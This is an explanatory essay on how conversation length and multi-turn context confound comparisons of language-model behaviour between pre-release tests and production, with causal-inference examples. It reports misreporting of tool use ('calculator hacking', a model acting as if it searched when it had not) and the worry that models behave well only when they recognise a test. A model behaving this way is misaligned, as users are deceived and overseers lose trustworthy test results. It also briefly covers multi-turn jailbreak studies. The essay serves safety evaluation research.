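# Conversation length and multi-turn context as confounds in comparisons of model behaviour

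## What is compared, and how long real conversations are

Developers measure the behaviour of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in tests before release and in real use afterwards. When the two measurements disagree, the model may have recognised the tests and behaved differently in them, but the conversations may also have been of different kinds. A test may consist of a single question, whereas a real user may send forty messages, upload documents and change the subject. A model's behaviour can shift over such a conversation for reasons unrelated to testing. Conversation length is then a confounder, a factor that differs between the two groups being compared and itself affects the outcome.

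OpenAI found such a disagreement for its model GPT-5.4. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often the model would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply and graded that reply. Without looking at the production figures, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000. The rate in production was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high.

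The two rates alone could not show whether GPT-5.4 had recognised the test and behaved better in it, or whether the error had another source. Williams and colleagues therefore made two further comparisons. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared the result with its real replies there, which isolates the effect of the test environment. They also compared its answers to old and new conversations within the same environment, which isolates the effect of the conversations. Most of the error appears to have come from the environment, and they suspect a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production. With a perfect copy of the production environment, their largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

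Developers make the comparison despite these traps because test results alone can mislead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the worry that a model may behave well only because it treats its situation as a test, in which case a clean test record gives little assurance about deployment. Such a model would be expected to misbehave more often in production, but the same would be expected if production users asked for riskier things, tools failed more often or conversations ran longer. Production rates also vary when no test is involved. For the median category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a single deployment than between one model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt over the same period make that result harder to interpret.

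### Terms

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply. For example, a conversation has two turns if a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets one, then pastes in the error message it produced and gets a corrected formula. Some studies count messages instead, which roughly doubles the figure.

*Context length* is the number of tokens (the words or fragments of words in which a language model processes text) that the model reads before it replies. These include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation history, any documents and the results of tool calls such as web searches. Context length does not depend only on turn count. If the user had attached a 300-page manual to the first message, the conversation would still have had two turns, but the context would have been more than a hundred thousand tokens long.

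A *prefix* is the part of a conversation up to and including the user message that the model must answer next. In the spreadsheet example, the prefix for the second reply is the request, the faulty formula and the pasted error message, plus any system prompt. Testers can give a prefix to a different model and generate a new reply, which is called replay. The GPT-5.4 forecast relied on this procedure.

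*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort tests from real traffic, it relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. The model may note in its reasoning that a task looks like an exam and then solve it as it would any other.

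*Long-context degradation* is worse behaviour caused by the length or content of the context, regardless of how the model represents its situation. Suppose a user in production asks in the first message for answers only in French, and the model switches to English at turn 30, thousands of tokens after the instruction. The same thing would happen in a 30-turn test. A two-turn test would miss the fault, and an analyst who compared that test with production would see a difference that looks just like one caused by evaluation awareness.

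### How long production conversations run

All this matters only if real conversations are longer than tests, and the public evidence for that is weaker than one might expect. The main source is WildChat, a log that researchers use extensively. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built it by offering the public free access to chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, hosted on Hugging Face, in exchange for consent to publish anonymised transcripts. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and some 59% of these ended after a single turn. Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) drew a random sample of roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations and found that about 67% had two user turns or fewer. In 3% of the sample, the user sent only a greeting.

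Other collections are more recent or cover other products. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude made public through share links, and compares them with a later, larger release of WildChat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analyses a random sample of 175,061 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. These contain 796,838 messages, counting both sides, or about 2.3 turns per conversation.

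| Collection | Period | Mean turns | Median turns | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release (Zhao and colleagues) | April 2023 to May 2024 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.7% go beyond 10 turns |
| WildChat, larger release (Yan and colleagues) | 2023 to July 2025 | 1.6 | 1 | no figure |
| ShareChat (Yan and colleagues) | April 2023 to October 2025 | 4.6 | 2 | outliers in the hundreds of turns |
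| Bing Copilot (Hicke and Tomlinson) | April to September 2024 | about 2.3 | no figure | no figure |

The typical chat in these logs is short. Where both figures exist, the mean is well above the median, which usually indicates a few very long conversations. Each collection is biased in its own way. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share, so it probably leans towards those they found worth showing. It also mixes products that people use differently, with means ranging from 1.4 turns on Perplexity, a search-oriented service, to 5.3 on ChatGPT. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, WildChat over-represents highly active users and contains a large share of automated traffic that reuses the same template with new content. That traffic surged in the later months and probably explains much of the drop in the mean from 2.5 to 1.6. On Bing Copilot, by contrast, the number of user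 messages per conversation rose about one and a half times within six months.

Average length also depends on the counting rule. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, counted pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, which excludes one-turn conversations. They found a mean of 3.3 pairs for WildChat, restricted to American English, and 6.9 for ShareChat. Excluding one-turn conversations raises the mean, although counting pairs lowers it because a conversation normally has one pair fewer than it has turns. Anyone who quotes an average length therefore has to say which conversations it includes.

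Chat logs of this kind also leave out much of what models now do. An average conversation in the first release of WildChat has fewer than 2,000 tokens, at about 740 per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had only about four turns, but each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred, and the model wrote about 2,400 words per turn. Over four turns, that is nearly 10,000 words of model output, and the context also includes the files the model opened and the results of the commands it ran. These sessions therefore have about as many turns as a chat but a much longer context.

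The number of human turns needed for the same kind of work can also depend on the product. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat and Cowork products, while the median Claude Code session with the same kind of output contained a single human prompt. Length also varies with the task. Among work-related chat and Cowork conversations, those about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. A sample of long conversations therefore contains a different mix of tasks from a sample of short ones.

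Length has grown mostly among the longest interactions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Duration is only a rough proxy for token count, but the pattern is consistent with the chat logs. If production differs from testing in length, the difference is more likely to be in the longest conversations and in agentic work than in ordinary chats.

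A comparison can miss those parts. The ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues used as their main measure of production excluded the coding agent Codex, the API, enterprise customers and all conversations with file attachments. They applied these filters for privacy and technical reasons, and they examined internal Codex traffic separately. Still, the "production" traffic behind their headline figures probably lacks many of the longest contexts.

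### How long tests run

Nobody appears to have published a survey of turn counts across the common safety tests, so the evidence here comes from individual tests, whose designs vary widely. The tests that Williams and colleagues compared with production include AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-Bench, in which a model repairs software. Both usually take one turn, but an AIME problem has a short context, while the context of a SWE-Bench task grows with every file the model opens. MT-bench, an older test of chat quality on which Zhao and colleagues scored their own model, grades a first and a second turn. Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing a model's conduct in high-stakes situations, generates synthetic multi-turn conversations.

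Other tests are far longer than ordinary chats. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) places yes-or-no questions at the end of conversations of 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns. It treats 16 turns as an average length, which is many times the median in any of the public logs above. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a benchmark of long-term memory, uses chats that average 107 turns at 128,000 tokens and 7,757 turns at ten million. Both papers test capability, so they provide little evidence about the length of safety tests, but they show that not all tests are short.

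The most direct comparison comes from customer service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 production conversations with a company's service agent with 1,000 conversations in which a language model played the customer. The production conversations had a median of three user turns, and 24.3% had only one, while the simulated ones had a median of six. But the longest conversations were in production, where the 95th percentile was ten user turns. The simulation stopped every conversation at eight, a limit that a quarter of them reached. A single average would have hidden both differences. The simulated customers also wrote much more, with a median of 111 words against 19 in production.

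### Counting conversations and counting turns

Long conversations carry more weight when an analyst counts turns instead of conversations. If 90 of 100 conversations have 2 turns and the other 10 have 60, the long ones contain 77% of the turns (600 of 780). An analyst who samples conversations at random will draw a long one 10% of the time, but sampling turns at random will draw from a long conversation about three times in four. About 64% of the sampled turns will come after turn 10, which 90 of the 100 conversations never reach.

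Long conversations also hold a disproportionate share of turns in WildChat, though less markedly. Conversations of more than ten turns make up 3.7% of the first release, but they must hold at least 16% of all turns because each has at least eleven.

Rates of misbehaviour inherit the difference. Suppose that, for whatever reason, a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its replies in the short conversations and in 0.5% of its replies in the long ones. Over all 780 turns the expected rate is

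(180 × 0.1% + 600 × 0.5%) / 780 ≈ 0.41%.

If the analyst instead picks one reply from each conversation, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.14%. Both figures are correct for the same logs, but this one gives every conversation equal weight, whereas the earlier one gives every reply equal weight.

Many reports give a different quantity again, the share of conversations in which the behaviour occurs at least once. This share rises with length even when the model's behaviour stays constant. If every reply goes wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, a conversation of *n* turns contains at least one bad reply with probability

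1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *p* = 0.1% this gives 0.2% at 2 turns and 5.8% at 60. Averaged over the 100 conversations, the share is 0.76%. A test suite of only two-turn conversations would give 0.2%, so production would look almost four times as bad even though the model behaves identically at every turn. Per-turn rates would be 0.1% on both sides and show no gap, but they cannot remove a difference caused by a real change in behaviour late in a conversation.

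Published work samples both turns and conversations, sometimes in the same study. For ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, so a long conversation counted in proportion to its turns. For WildChat, they sampled conversations and regenerated the last reply in each, so a conversation of one turn counted as much as one of fifty. Their forecasts from WildChat missed the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. They take this to mean that prefixes work best when they resemble the traffic a model will receive, which is plausible, particularly as WildChat is two to three years older. The change of sampling unit may also explain some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from the two averages alone.

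Studies of agents can use an even smaller unit, the individual tool call. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from its API and cautioned that the sample over-represents deployments with many calls in sequence, such as software work with repeated edits to files. By Anthropic's figures, a typical Claude Code session has four turns with about ten actions each, so it would count once in a sample of sessions but about forty times in a sample of actions.

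## How conversation length distorts a comparison

Even when an analyst uses the same counting unit for a test and for production, the two rates can differ because of length, evaluation awareness or what the users want. Epidemiologists and social scientists keep such possibilities apart with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from one factor to another if the first may affect the second. For a single reply by a language model, the diagram can look like this:

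```
setting → user and topic → length so far → evaluation awareness → behaviour
```

Each factor may also act directly on any factor further to the right. The setting (test or production) largely determines who writes and about what. It also affects length, since a tester may stop every conversation at eight turns. It affects awareness because tests contain evaluation cues. It can also affect behaviour directly if a tool works differently in the test environment, which is probably part of what went wrong with the GPT-5.4 forecast. The user and topic can affect awareness too. When Williams and colleagues had a detector sort tests from production traffic, its false alarms in production came largely from users informally trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

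"Length so far" means the turn count and context length when the model writes the reply. The diagram leaves out the conversation's final length because most replies are written before the conversation reaches it.

### Confounder, mediator or part of the forecast

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model behaves differently when it is aware of being tested, and compares replies in which it recognised a test with replies in which it didn't. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) defines confounding as the bias that arises when treatment and outcome share a cause. Here awareness is the treatment, and the length of the conversation so far is a shared cause if it affects both awareness and behaviour. If short conversations were easier to recognise as tests and long ones made the model careless, the "aware" replies would look better even if awareness had no effect.

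Such a bias can be strong enough to reverse a result. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But doctors had mostly chosen the less invasive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat. Surgery had a higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%).

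Conversation length can confound the comparison even if it has no effect on awareness. Tests may be both shorter and easier to recognise than production conversations. If so, the setting affects both awareness and length, and length affects behaviour. *Causal Inference* uses the term "backdoor path" for a non-causal route like this, which starts with an arrow into the treatment (here, awareness). The analyst can block it by comparing replies from conversations of similar length or from a single setting.

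Staying within one setting also gives an analyst more variation in whether tests are recognisable. The detector that Williams and colleagues used classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations, so a comparison across settings has hardly any unrecognisable tests to compare with the recognisable ones. In the two groups of alignment tests (tests of whether a model pursues goals its developer doesn't want), the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of samples in one group and 26.8% in the other. An analyst could compare those samples with the rest, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

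Length becomes a mediator, a step on the causal path from setting to behaviour, if the question is whether moving a model from test to production changes its behaviour by any route. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that controlling for a mediator leaves only the effects that do not pass through it. A developer may want this, for instance if the effect of length is already known and the aim is to find other differences. But comparing conversations of equal length doesn't isolate those differences cleanly, because the users also differ. A test conversation reaches turn 30 because a tester wrote it that way, while a production user who reaches turn 30 had a reason to go on. The analyst has to account for this difference separately.

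A forecast of how often the model will misbehave in production doesn't try to isolate the effect of any one factor, so it has to include long conversations in their actual proportions. In the earlier example of 90 short and 10 long conversations, the model would misbehave in 0.41% of replies. An analyst who kept only the conversations as short as the tests would report 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of about four. That restriction could make sense in a study of awareness, but not in a forecast. A new product with longer sessions would need a new forecast for the same reason.

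### When behaviour determines length

Up to this point length has come before the reply. Final length comes after all the replies and partly depends on them:

```
reply 1 → user stays or leaves → reply 2 → user stays or leaves → … → final length
```

A refusal can end a conversation, flattery can prolong it, and an error can lead the user to try again. At every step, the user's patience and the difficulty of the task also affect whether the conversation continues.

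Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, show how much a conversation's final length can reveal about behaviour. They had a language model attack four models, one of them a copy of itself, with requests that escalated over several turns. An attack ended when it succeeded or reached the eight-turn limit. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish successful from failed attacks in a set of 7,525, using the path that each conversation traced through a numerical representation of its text. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Almost all of this performance came from length, since failed attacks ran to the limit while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. Removing the turn count from the inputs made no difference, because the path gets longer with every turn and so still indicates length.

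Ozmen and Majumdar then used only the first six turns of each conversation, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. This removed the length signal but also changed the sample. Only 2,926 attacks had lasted six turns, and 21.9% of them succeeded, compared with 69.6% in the full set. These figures imply that nearly all the failed attacks stayed in the sample but only about one in eight of the successful ones, so the 21.9% figure understates the attackers' overall success rate by a factor of three.

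The paper recommends reporting results with and without equalised length and using the gap between them to measure how serious the confound is. This is useful advice, but the gap also reflects how equalising length changes which conversations remain.

A post-treatment variable is one that the treatment can affect. When an analyst compares two models, the treatment is the choice of model, and final conversation length is a post-treatment variable because each model's replies influence it. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain the danger of conditioning on such a variable with an imaginary trial of a civics course meant to raise voter turnout. The researcher randomly assigns students to the course, measures their interest in politics afterwards and compares only those with low interest. In the untreated group,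 these students include many whom the course would have made interested. In the treated group, they are the students who stayed uninterested despite the course, and they are disproportionately poor and unlikely to vote anyway. The course can therefore appear to lower turnout even if it didn't.

Montgomery and colleagues stress that this bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and that random assignment at the start doesn't prevent it. Of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 46.7% made the mistake of conditioning on something the treatment could have affected.

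*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that such a comparison still has a causal meaning if the post-treatment variable takes the same value under either treatment. For two language models, each conversation would have to run to the same length whichever model answered. A scripted test with a fixed number of turns meets this condition by design, but production conversations almost certainly don't, because users react to what they read.

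### A numerical case

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 2,000 conversations to two models, A and B, 1,000 to each. Each group has 200 conversations about hard tasks and 800 about easy ones. In its first replies, each model gets half of the hard tasks wrong and all of the easy ones right, for a total of 100 errors.

After a correct first reply, 20% of users go on to a tenth turn with either model. After an error, 60% do so with Model A, which asks what went wrong, and 10% with Model B, which only apologises.

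| First replies compared | Wrong with model A | Wrong with model B |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Conversations that reached turn 10 | 60 of 240 (25%) | 10 of 190 (5%) |
| Conversations that ended earlier | 40 of 760 (5%) | 90 of 810 (11%) |

The two models are equally accurate in their first replies. Yet model A looks nearly five times as bad as model B if the analyst compares only long conversations, and model B looks about twice as bad as model A if the analyst compares only short ones. Users react differently to the two models' errors, and the analyst would mistake this for a difference in accuracy.

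Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, trace biases of this kind to conditioning on a common effect. Here, the choice of model and the error both affect whether a conversation becomes long, so the two become associated among long conversations even though neither influences the other. They reserve the term "selection bias" for this structure and "confounding" for common causes. They note that a larger sample reduces chance associations but leaves structural ones unchanged. Collecting more conversations per model would therefore narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

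Public chat logs can contain a similar bias before any analysis begins. Suppose users shared the conversations now in ShareChat either because they were long and productive or because the model wrote something startling. Short conversations would then appear in the collection mostly when something startling happened, so they would look riskier than they are. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that selection can distort associations between variables, although researchers in population health often expect it to distort only estimates of how common something is.

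### Who is still there at turn 50

An analyst can avoid the error in the table by grouping replies by turn index, which is each reply's position in the conversation. Turn index is safer than final length because it is fixed before the model writes the reply. For first replies, this grouping gives the right answer of 10% for both models.

Comparing models at the same turn only partly corrects the distortion in later replies, because earlier replies have influenced which users are still there. In the numerical example, 80 of model A's 240 conversations at turn 10 involve hard tasks, 60 where the user stayed after an error and 20 where the model had answered correctly. Model B has 30 hard tasks among 190 conversations. If both models still get half of the hard tasks wrong and none of the easy ones, model A errs in 40 of 240 replies (17%) and model B in 15 of 190 (8%). Model B's error rate is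 about half of model A's, although it is no better at either kind of task, because more of its users with hard tasks have left.

Medical statisticians know this problem from studies of survival. Hernán and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an operation that lowers the risk of death in the first period and has no direct effect in the second. An unmeasured genetic trait protects some patients in both periods. Without the operation, patients who lack the trait tend to die early, so most survivors have it. The operation keeps more of the unprotected patients alive, and some of them die in the second period, so the operation appears harmful among patients who survived the first.

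According to *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*, treatment and risk factors become dependent among survivors even if they were unrelated at the start. Randomly assigning users to models therefore makes the groups in a chat log comparable at turn 1 but not at turn 50. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* attributes the problem to the uneven loss of susceptible people over time. In a chat log, the susceptible cases would be the conversations most likely to go wrong, and a model that causes users to abandon them early may have an excellent record in later turns.

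The same selection can distort a curve for a single model. If misbehaviour per reply rises from turn 5 to turn 50, the model may be getting worse as the conversation grows, or the users who stay for 50 turns may have been asking for riskier things from the start. An analyst can check the second explanation by comparing the early turns of conversations that became long with the early turns of other conversations. If the rate was already higher in the conversations that became long, part of the rise is probably selection. The check isn't conclusive, because a bad early reply may itself have prolonged the conversation.

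Recording task difficulty would solve the problem in the numerical example, since both models get half of the hard tasks wrong at turn 10, but real logs rarely contain such a clean difficulty label. Another option is replay, in which both models answer the same conversation prefixes. Both would err 17% of the time on the tenth-turn prefixes from model A's conversations and 8% of the time on those from model B's. Either set of prefixes would remove the spurious difference, provided that neither model reacts to another model having written the earlier replies.

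Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off at the sampled message, so nothing that happened later could affect the grade. But the level they measured still depends on which model's users supplied the prefixes, and theirs came from people who had kept talking to an earlier model. If the new model keeps different people talking, its late turns in production will contain a different mix of requests.

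### When awareness changes during the conversation

A model's awareness of being tested may change during a conversation, even though the choice of model does not. Suppose a model suspects a test at turn 3 and refuses a borderline request. The user responds with two pages of background, which makes the situation look more or less like a test. The added text may also change the model's answer regardless of whether it suspects a test. Context length at turn 4 then confounds the effect of awareness at turn 4, but it is also a consequence of awareness at turn 3.

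Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, analysed this structure in HIV treatment. Doctors decided whether to give the drug AZT partly based on a patient's CD4 count, a measure of the immune system that also predicts survival. Earlier AZT treatment had changed that count. According to Robins and colleagues, standard methods may give a biased estimate when a variable that changes over time predicts both the outcome and later treatment, and earlier treatment predicts later values of that variable. The estimate may be biased whether or not the analyst adjusts for the variable.

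In the chat, an analyst who ignores context length gets a confounded estimate of the effect of awareness at turn 4. Comparing only conversations with equal context length at turn 4 removes that confounding but biases the estimate for turn 3, for two reasons. First, awareness at turn 3 may have part of its effect by lengthening the context. Second, the comparison introduces selection bias. Users supply more background either because the model refused or because they are unusually persistent, so among conversations with long contexts, those without a refusal will have a larger share of persistent users. Hernán and colleagues describe the same trade-off for HIV treatment. The net bias depends on which of the two errors is larger.

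Robins and colleagues developed weighting methods for this situation, which analysts can apply to turn count and context length. A simpler option is to study only a single reply. The analyst freezes the history up to the user's message, varies only the evaluation cue and compares the next reply. Everything that could confound the comparison is then in the history, which is identical on both sides. However, the experiment can't detect effects that build up over several turns, as when evaluation awareness changes one reply, which then changes the user's next message. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. That result is some reassurance about average rates, but it may not hold for the longest conversations.

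### What travels with length

Length may also be associated with bad behaviour without causing it. Hernán and colleagues give the example that people who carry matches have more lung cancer, but only because smokers carry matches. Taking the matches away would not prevent any cancer. Similarly, misbehaviour could be more common at turn 40 because of what people talk about at that point.

Several other factors may vary with conversation length and affect the model's behaviour. Hard tasks take more turns and produce more errors even in a first reply. A person in a crisis may write for hours, and their messages would be difficult to answer well at any point in a conversation. Products also differ in the effects of an error, which may delete files in a coding session but produces a wrong sentence in a chat. A system prompt adds both length and instructions. If a company adds 5,000 tokens of rules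 and the model starts refusing more, either the extra length or the rules may be responsible, and it is rarely possible to tell which from production logs alone.

Logs may not record the confounding factor. Bottou and colleagues examined 4,000 pages of Bing search results to find out whether a popular advertisement at the top helps the one below it. At first it seemed to, because users clicked the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the system expected many clicks on the top one, and on 6.2% of the others. When they split the pages by the clicks the system expected on the second advertisement, the relation reversed in both groups. They think the most likely explanation is the user's intention, since people looking to buy something click more on all advertisements. They add that other, unknown confounders could reverse the result again. Users' reasons for continuing a chat are also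 hidden, and two 40-turn conversations may have little in common besides their length.

Length can also mislead when it is merely associated with something that makes the effect of awareness larger. Suppose awareness changes behaviour only in difficult tasks, and difficult tasks take longer. An analysis that splits conversations by length will find a larger effect of awareness in the long ones, even though length does not cause the difference. *Causal Inference* calls such a variable a surrogate effect modifier. In its example, heart transplants help more in expensive hospitals because the care there is better, so raising the price would not improve the results.

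An analyst adjusting for these factors has to consider when each arises. *Causal Inference* recommends adjusting for variables that block the backdoor paths and excluding anything the treatment may have affected. In a comparison of two models, the product, the system prompt and the user's opening request are fixed before either model replies, so the replies cannot have affected them. But a model that flatters may have led the user to the topic at turn 20, so that topic should be excluded.

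Bottou and colleagues regard randomised experiments as arguably the only correct solution, because random assignment is independent of all confounders, including unknown ones. A tester can apply this to length by randomly placing the same request at turn 2 or turn 20 of a conversation. The user's situation and the difficulty of the request then no longer vary with length. However, the tester has to fill the 18 extra turns, and their content becomes part of the treatment.

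## Tokens, turns and scattered information: what a longer context changes

A tester who moves a request from turn 2 to turn 20 changes several things at once. The model reads more tokens before it replies, and they arrive in more turns. The details it needs may lie in several messages instead of one. The context also contains more of the model's own earlier answers, including any wrong ones. In production, hours or days may have passed since the first message. Experimenters have varied most of these separately, and the effects differ in size, shape and sometimes direction.

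### More tokens around the same task

Token count is the easiest to vary, because a tester can add text around a task without changing the task itself. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Refusals Fail* with AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks in which a model works as an agent with simulated tools, such as a search engine or an account on X. They used the easiest version of each task, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that planning ability would not limit the results. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, texts related to the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks that the model was supposed to ignore.

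GPT-4.1-nano accepts inputs of up to a million tokens, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% without padding to 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast accepts two million tokens, but its score dropped steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 and reached zero at 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 percentage points on harmless tasks. GPT-5 also looked stable, but Hadeliya and colleagues tested it on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens, partly because longer runs were expensive.

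Padding of the same length harmed performance to different degrees depending on its content and position. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest when the padding was fiction, followed by related texts, random tokens and then descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated faster when the padding came after the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to connect its actions to a distant instruction, which it rarely had to do in training.

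Production contexts can resemble either arrangement. The tokens come before the task when a user pastes in a long report and then asks a question, and after it when a user sets a rule in the first message and then works with the model for fifty turns. If the padding results carry over, the second user should see more errors at the same context length.

### Refusals when ability falls too

On harmful tasks, the refusal rates of two models moved in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. It fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but halved according to the results section, which would leave it near 40%.

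Judging by the scores on harmless tasks, a long context did not make GPT-4.1-nano safer or Grok 4 Fast more dangerous, although these rates alone suggest that it did. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its fewer refusals did not lead to completed harmful tasks.

For GPT-4.1-nano, a rough calculation can separate refusal from inability. If refused tasks scored nothing, the score on harmful tasks would be

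(1 − refusal rate) × score on the tasks the model attempts.

The rise in refusals from 5% to 40% would then reduce the score to 63% of its starting value (0.60 / 0.95), but the score actually fell to about a third. The score on attempted tasks must therefore have fallen to about 53% of its starting value (0.33 / 0.63), close to the halving on harmless tasks. Lost ability thus contributed at least as much as refusal. This estimate is rough because a model that refuses halfway through a task can earn partial credit for the steps it completed.

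Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A developer who compares refusals in short tests with refusals in long production contexts therefore also needs to test harmless tasks at both lengths. Hadeliya and colleagues also found cases in which the model called tools before refusing. A refusal rate counts these the same as immediate refusals, even though some of the harm may already have happened.

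### More turns before the same question

*Is Length Really A Liability?* tests three small open-weight models on the same 999 yes-or-no questions after conversations of different lengths. The models could also answer "I don't know". The earlier turns contained one of four kinds of filler: procedural confirmations with no content, talk about related subjects, similar talk with invented terms, or talk that pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

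All three models gave more correct answers relative to wrong ones as conversations with procedural filler got longer. Phi-4-mini improved with length under every kind of filler. Only Qwen2.5 became significantly less accurate, and only with misleading filler. It also said "I don't know" less often in those conversations, so it more often gave wrong answers with apparent confidence.

Each additional turn also added tokens, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But at the same number of turns, whether a model got better or worse could depend on the filler's content. Some of the improvement may have little to do with length. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat answered only 14% of the questions correctly without any earlier turns, so almost any context could have helped it.

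*AttuneBench* by Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found no clear effect of turn count on much stronger models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Eleven people held 200 conversations with older chatbots, mostly on personal subjects, and annotated every turn. Eleven newer models then read the transcripts and predicted the annotations. Lubrano and colleagues compared the 162 conversations of five or six turns with the 38 of seven to eleven. The models' overall scores differed between the two groups by at most 1.3 points out of 100, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

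All the tested models read the same transcripts, so their own replies could not affect conversation length. However, as Lubrano and colleagues acknowledge, 38 long conversations give the comparison little power to detect a modest effect. The conversations also ran to only eleven turns at most, so an effect that begins at turn 20 could not have appeared.

The same data do show a small decline within conversations. Pooled over all models, the models' agreement with participants about what the chatbot had just done fell from 0.866 in the first third to 0.832 in the last third. Comparing whole conversations can easily miss such a decline, because long conversations also include early turns.

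### One instruction in several pieces

Users often don't state all their requirements in the first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the details arrive one at a time. They started with complete instructions from existing benchmarks. In one, the model must work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The researchers used GPT-4o to split each instruction into pieces, then checked and edited the result. The first piece contains only the goal, here finding out how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Each later piece adds one detail, such as how fast the snowballs melt.

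Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, reworded to fit the conversation. The tested model was not told that more details would follow and could reply freely, for example with a question or a solution. The system scored every solution, and the conversation ended with the first correct one or when no pieces were left to reveal. The tested model could therefore attempt a problem several times, which if anything favours the multi-turn condition.

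For comparison, the model received either the original instruction or all the pieces as a bulleted list, in a single turn. The list is the important control because splitting an instruction could have lost information or produced awkward wording. The models' scores with the list averaged 95.1% of their scores with the original, so the rewording had little effect.

When the pieces arrived over several turns, models lost an average of 39% of the score they got with the original instruction in a single turn, across six tasks and 15 models. A figure caption in the paper gives 35%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on writing code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The other tasks were calls to software interfaces, maths word problems, captions for tables and summaries of about twenty documents. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones, and the two reasoning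 models did no better than the rest.

Two smaller experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggest that the number of turns was not the main cause. In one, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. Performance dropped with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. In the other, the user supplied a ten-sentence German text two sentences at a time and asked for a translation of everything so far. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole text at once. The models could translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones, whereas the detail that snowballs melt changes the entire answer to Jay's problem.

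### Lost ability or lost consistency

An average of 60% can mean that a model always solves six problems in ten and never solves the others, or that it solves every problem six times out of ten. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per condition to distinguish these cases. They define a model's *aptitude* on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores, roughly its best performance, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

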